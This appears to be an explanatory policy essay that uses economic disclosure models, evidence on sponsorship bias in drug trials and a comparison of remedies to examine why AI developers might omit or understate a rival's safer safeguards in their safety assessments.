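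Mandatory audits would remove that last weakness, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. But an auditor with several AI clients might not compare them. Large accounting firms audit competing companies and keep each client's information separate. If auditors check each developer only against its own published framework, A and B could both pass even if B's safeguards were far better. The hospital would benefit more if auditors had to measure the same harms in the same way at every company and publish the results.

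## Why would an assessor omit or understate a rival's safer option, and what corrects it?

Company A can usually test B's assistant through the public interface and publish whether it did better than A's own. It may still decide not to, because the executives who approve the assessment also have to sell A's product.

### What A gains by saying little

The most obvious risk of candour for A is lost sales, because a hospital that learns that B's assistant is safer may buy it instead. Candour could also hurt A in a lawsuit. In the US, an injured patient who sues usually has to point to a safer alternative design. If A's own assessment named B's assistant as safer, it would give the patient's lawyers much of the evidence they need, and it would prove that A knew about the safer option before the accident.

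Matching B may also be expensive. Once A acknowledges that B has a better safeguard, A's board, customers and any regulator can ask why A doesn't have it too. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one company commits to a measure, others find it harder to call the measure impractical. A company that has called a safeguard unworkable therefore has a reason not to mention that a rival uses it.

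Finally, some companies' frameworks let them relax their safeguards if a rival's are weaker, so a company can save money if the rival looks careless. Williams and colleagues note that mitigations can be slow and costly and companies may worry about falling behind less careful competitors, although no framework gives this as a reason.

Understating B's safety helps A whether A is citing B as a safer rival or as a more dangerous one. Suppose the true rates of harmful answers are 0.6% for A's assistant and 0.4% for B's, and A reports B's rate as 0.9%. Readers don't learn that a rate one-third lower than A's is achievable. They also come to believe that B's assistant gives harmful answers 50% more often than A's, which A could cite as a reason to drop a safeguard.

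Comparing many companies' assessments would not remove this bias. If five companies each tilted their comparisons in their own favour, all five could report that the other four were less safe.

An assessor sometimes benefits from describing rivals favorably. Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to sabotage research at other AI companies was stronger if those companies looked careful. Readers therefore need to ask which conclusion would benefit the assessor in each comparison.

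A's staff can bias a comparison without lying by rechecking only the results that make B look good.

### Why A might prefer not to look

A can avoid most of these problems by never comparing its product with B's. It then has no comparison to disclose, and none in its files that could embarrass it in court. If A has promised to match a better safeguard once it has strong evidence of one, as Anthropic has, it also never gets the evidence that would oblige it to do so.

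A company, A, that has never tested B's safeguards can also defend its claims about itself more easily, for example under California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It can say it believed its own safeguards were the best, although a judge might not think that belief reasonable.

If a company's assessment leaves out a comparison with a rival's safer option, the document will look the same whether the company never made the comparison or made it and disliked the result. How much readers can infer from the omission depends on whether they can tell which happened.

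### When readers can treat silence as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling boxes of apples who alone knows how many are in each box. The seller may not lie but may withhold information. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the box has no label, they conclude that it is empty. The seller therefore does best to print the true number.

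Paul Milgrom reached the same result, which economists call unravelling, in *Good News and Bad News*, also from 1981. In A's case, the bad news is a large safety lead for B. Suppose A hides only leads in the top half of the possible range. Readers who know this will take silence to mean a lead of about 75% of the maximum, so A would rather disclose a lead of 60%. If A hides only leads above 75%, readers will guess 87.5%, and A would rather disclose a lead of 80%. At each step, fewer leads are worth hiding, until A gains nothing by hiding any.

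Smith proves in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that no other outcome can last. In A's case, the average lead it hides is larger than the smallest, so A would always do better to reveal the smallest.

Unravelling depends on buyers knowing that the seller has counted the apples. If they know this, then by this reasoning a law against lying would be enough, without a disclosure requirement. California and New York already forbid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

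### When A may not know

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would change the share price but not the earnings. His explanation was that investors may not know whether a manager has any news. A manager without news usually cannot prove it, so silence is not necessarily a bad sign. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that a seller with sufficiently bad news can therefore stay silent and look like one with no news.

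A simple version of the model shows how much A can hide. Let d be B's safety lead, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (no lead) to 1 (the largest lead that readers consider possible). A knows d with probability p. Readers know p, but not whether A knows d. A wants them to believe that d is small, so it publishes d only if d is below a cut-off t, the value they would assume if A published nothing.

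A can be silent for two reasons:

- It does not know d. This has probability 1 − p, and the average lead is then ½.
- It knows that d is above t. This has probability p(1 − t), and the average lead is then (1 + t)/2.

After silence, readers estimate the lead by averaging the two cases, weighted by their probabilities:

[(1 − p) × ½ + p(1 − t) × (1 + t)/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p(1 − t)] = (1 − pt²) ÷ [2(1 − pt)]

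If the lead is exactly t, A gains nothing by either hiding or publishing it, so the readers' estimate after silence must also be t. Setting the expression equal to t and multiplying out gives:

pt² − 2t + 1 = 0

This equation has two solutions, but when p is below 1, only one of them lies between 0 and 1:

t = (1 − √(1 − p)) ÷ p

| Chance that A knows the lead (p) | Largest lead A publishes (t) | Chance that A is silent | Chance that A is silent and hiding a lead |
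|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 71% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 32% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 10% | 9% |
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

A duty to search raises p, which narrows the range of leads that A gains by hiding. At p = 0.5, A hides every lead above 0.59. At p = 0.9, it hides only those above 0.76. If readers are certain that A has looked, it hides nothing.

However, a duty to search makes concealment rare only if it binds nearly everyone. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 leaves the overall chance that A hides something almost unchanged, because A finds more leads that it would like to hide. Readers still benefit, since A publishes more results and they can be more suspicious when it doesn't. Only 29% of silent companies are hiding a lead at p = 0.5, compared with 68% at p = 0.9.

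For real companies, p depends on what the comparison covers. Readers can reasonably assume that a large developer has tried its rivals' public products, so they should be suspicious if it never mentions how those products behave. A probably can't see B's internal monitoring, so readers should infer much less if A never mentions it.

### The cost of speaking

A may stay silent even if everyone knows that it has the facts. Smith also describes a model from 1983, by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia, in which disclosure itself has a cost. For A, this could be the risk of a lawsuit. Let the cost be c, measured on the same scale as the lead. A now publishes only if d + c is less than the readers' estimate after silence. If A always knows the lead, the cut-off satisfies:

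t + c = (1 + t)/2, so t = 1 − 2c

With a cost of 0.1, A hides the largest 20% of leads, and with a cost of 0.5 or more, it publishes nothing. The two reasons for silence also combine, so if p is 0.9, adding a cost of 0.1 lowers the cut-off from 0.76 to about 0.65.

In the model, the cost is the same for every lead, an assumption that Smith says is commonly criticized. A's legal exposure probably grows with B's lead, because a patient's lawyers would emphasize a large difference more than a small one. A would then have even more reason to hide large leads, which are the ones the hospital most needs to know about.

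### What the models assume

Above all, these models assume that anyone can check what the seller discloses. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which a buyer can easily verify, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". If nobody can check A's figure for B's lead, A can publish 0.1 whatever the truth is. Sensible readers will then ignore the figure, and they will learn nothing from A's silence either.

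A comparison of two public products is fairly easy to verify, since B or a university can repeat the tests if A gives the dates, versions and method. A's assessment of its own monitoring is harder to verify, because the hospital can't check it, though an external reviewer may be able to. An impression among A's staff is the hardest of the three to verify.

Where buyers cannot verify quality, Grossman suggests a warranty tied to something they can observe later, such as whether a car breaks down. A could promise the hospital a refund if an independent test within six months finds B's assistant safer by more than A reported. A would hesitate to promise this if it knew that B's assistant was much safer than it had reported. But the warranty requires a test that both sides accept, and B may have changed its assistant before the test. No company could pay the compensation for catastrophic harms.

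The models also assume that readers consider what an assessor's silence might mean. If the hospital simply takes A's silence to mean that B has no lead, A can hide any lead B has, whatever the value of p.

The models may be too pessimistic in another respect. Grossman deliberately assumes that the seller will never deal with the buyer again, which makes hiding bad news as attractive as possible. Smith notes that real managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, and suggests that they may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits over late disclosure. AI companies also sell to the same customers year after year. Anthropic published its favourable findings about OpenAI's o3 in 2025, though no rule required it to.

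### Evidence from drug trials

Medicine is the easiest field in which to study whether self-interested comparisons favor the party making them, because companies often pay for trials that compare their own drug with a competitor's. Comparing industry-funded trials with independent ones can mislead, because a company may choose to test its best drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials that tested the same combinations of drugs but had different funders.

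For example, Wyeth paid for 14 trials that compared its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Three trials prove very little, but Oostrom extended the comparison to double-blind trials of 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics, in which neither the patients nor the doctors treating them knew who was receiving which drug.

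| Result for a drug | Without its maker's involvement | With its maker's involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness relative to the other treatments, in standard deviations | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Chance of a statistically significant improvement | 24% | 34% |
| Chance of being the most effective drug in the trial | 39% | 67% |

The first row amounts to a 49% increase in apparent effectiveness. Most of the difference arose because companies were more likely to publish trials in which their own drug did well. When Oostrom added unpublished trials, much of the effect disappeared. Oostrom found no sign that companies had biased the trials through their choice of doses, patients or treatment length, but could not rule out differences missing from the records. The study measured how well psychiatric drugs worked, not how safe they were.

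Earlier research used the simpler comparison but covered far more of medicine. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* cites a 2012 review by Cochrane, a network that evaluates medical research. The review combined 48 studies and found that industry-funded trials were 32% more likely to report a positive outcome (95% interval 21% to 44%). Yet these trials did no worse on standard checks for bias. One possible explanation was that their conclusions went further than their data justified. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that a 2017 update, covering 75 studies of more than 8,000 trials, reached similar results.

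Not every field shows the pattern. In surgery, five studies found a link between funding and results, and six did not. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link in 67 trials of additives to infant formula. Conclusions were positive in 80% of the industry-funded trials and 64% of the independent ones, but only 11 trials were clearly independent, too few to reveal a moderate bias.

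*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. All of these trials were highly cited and had some industry funding, so they do not show what wholly independent researchers would have found.

The evidence gives reason to suspect A's comparison in general, but it doesn't show how much to correct it, so it doesn't justify adding 49% to A's estimate of B's lead. The bias in AI could well be larger than in drug trials, which have standard outcomes and strict procedures that A's tests may lack. It could also be smaller, because anyone can repeat a test of a public AI assistant for much less than the $35 million that a late-stage drug trial costs on average.

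### Four remedies compared

A comparison can go wrong in several ways, and no single remedy deals with all of them.

| Remedy | A never looks | A hides a result | A picks a flattering test | B exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded duty to search | Helps | Helps | Little effect | No effect |
| Right of reply for B | Helps if B may comment uninvited | Helps if B may comment uninvited | Helps | Creates the opportunity |
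| Reviewer without a stake | Helps if it can order tests | Helps if it sees every result | Helps if it chooses the test | Helps if it can inspect B |
| Protection from liability | Helps a little | Helps a little | No effect | No effect |

### A recorded duty to search

Under this remedy, A would write down in advance which rivals it will test, for which harms and by what method. It would later publish the list, with each result or a reason for withholding it. Readers would then know that A had looked, and would notice if a result were missing.

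Medicine tried something similar in 2005, when an international committee of medical journal editors began requiring researchers to register trials in advance if they wanted to publish in its journals. Oostrom finds that the sponsorship effect was significantly smaller after the change, and also smaller among registered trials than unregistered ones. Attitudes toward transparency and other rules about it were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decrease.

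The duty has to cover searching as well as publishing. Suppose A had to publish whatever it found but could choose whether to look. In the model above, the average published lead would be 0.5, which is also what readers would assume about a company that had not looked. A would gain nothing on average by looking, so even a small legal risk would deter it.

The main weakness is that A still chooses what to test. Oostrom notes that drug companies tend to select weaker drugs for comparison, and A could test its assistant only against poor rivals. The record should include the rival that A's staff consider most likely to be safer.

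A can also choose a lenient test. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 60% chance that B's assistant is safer, and will buy A's only if that chance falls to 50% or lower. A picks a test that always favours its own assistant when it is safer, and favours it two-thirds of the time when B's is safer. The test will favour A in 80% of cases: the 40% in which A's assistant is safer, plus two-thirds of the other 60%. After a favourable result, the hospital thinks the two assistants are equally likely to be the safer one, so it buys from A. A can publish everything honestly and still make the sale in 80% of cases, although its assistant is safer in only 40%.

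*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) shows that a company may not have to commit to a test in advance to get this advantage. Under general conditions, someone who runs tests in private and discloses only some of them, to readers who don't know how many tests were possible, can do as well as someone who commits to a test beforehand. Requiring A to publish its chosen test is therefore not enough if A may choose any test it likes.

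### A right of reply

A could send B the draft comparison, give B two weeks to answer and publish the answer alongside it. B knows things A doesn't, such as how B's monitoring works, and has a strong incentive to point out an unfair test. Consultation under REACH worked this way, with rival paint makers supplying much of the evidence against the lead pigments.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine when competition between interested parties reveals the facts. Competition is not generally enough if the decision-maker is inexperienced or poorly informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need to know the subject and see through the parties' tactics. That is encouraging for the hospital, since every sale A makes is one B loses.

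However, both companies want the hospital to buy an AI assistant, so neither has much reason to say so if both products are too risky for a certain ward, or if a third company's assistant is safer. Accepting comments from anyone, as REACH does, would partly solve this, because the third company could point out its safer assistant itself.

Replies also let B exaggerate. Suppose B's assistant gives harmful answers 0.4% of the time, and B's monitoring prevents half of the resulting harm. B's true rate of harm is then 0.2%, but if B claims its monitoring prevents 95%, the rate appears to be 0.02%. A cannot check the claim, and the hospital might believe it. Milgrom and Roberts assume that the parties provide verifiable information, so their encouraging result does not apply here.

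A should therefore publish B's claim, labeled as a claim, and recalculate the comparison only as far as B supplies evidence. If B supplies none, A should give the full range of results, from those if B's monitoring prevents nothing to those if it works as well as B says. A should not conclude from the missing evidence that the monitoring is useless, because B may be protecting a trade secret.

The prospect of an unreliable reply may not make A much more candid either. Guttman and Kremer (2024) model a company that knows news about it, real or fake, may come from another source. The company still never discloses sufficiently bad news, always discloses sufficiently good news, and sometimes discloses news in between. By analogy, A might still hide B's largest leads and hope that readers dismiss B's reply as advertising.

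### A reviewer without a stake

An independent reviewer can choose a test before knowing which company it will favor, and can see the comparisons that A dropped. If the lenient test in the example were replaced with one that missed B's lead only 5% of the time, the hospital would buy from A in about 43% of cases instead of 80%, much closer to the 40% in which A's assistant is safer.

The reviewer needs the complete list of A's comparisons, including those that A abandoned halfway. In drug trials, most of the sponsorship effect came from unpublished trials, which suggests that even a careful check of the results A chose to publish would miss most of the problem.

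Few developers have promised even internal checks of this kind. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks and gave seven of them 0% for the involvement of internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also 0%. Internal auditors would be better than nothing, but A pays their salaries, and they benefit if A sells more.

An outside reviewer may also have a stake. If A selects and pays the reviewer, the reviewer could lose the next contract by writing a harsh report. If it depends on A for access to unreleased models, it may soften its criticism to keep that access. A regulator or an industry fund could choose and pay the reviewer instead, so that A could not replace one that found in B's favour.

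Even an independent reviewer cannot check B's claims about its own monitoring if the reviewer sees only A's files. Embedded evaluators could check them if both companies allowed the comparison.

### Protection for candid comparisons

A legislature could also reduce the penalty for honesty by barring an injured person from using A's published comparison to prove that A's assistant was defective. US law already has a similar rule for repairs. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if a company makes its product safer after an accident, the injured person generally cannot use that change to prove that the original product was defective. Without such a rule, a company might hesitate to fix the fault.

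In the model, this protection lowers c, the cost of speaking. If p is 0.9 and c falls from 0.1 to zero, A publishes leads of up to 0.76 instead of 0.65. A still hides the largest quarter of leads, because the protection doesn't reduce lost sales or the expense of matching B.

The protection could also be unfair to victims. A might admit in a comparison that B's method would prevent a kind of injury, do nothing for two years, and then keep the admission out of court when a patient suffered that injury. The law could reduce this risk by protecting only honest comparisons that A publishes before any accident, and by letting A's admission count against it if A had ignored a cheap remedy. The law should also protect only A's statement, not the underlying facts, so that a patient's lawyers could still run the same tests on B's assistant and show the court the results.
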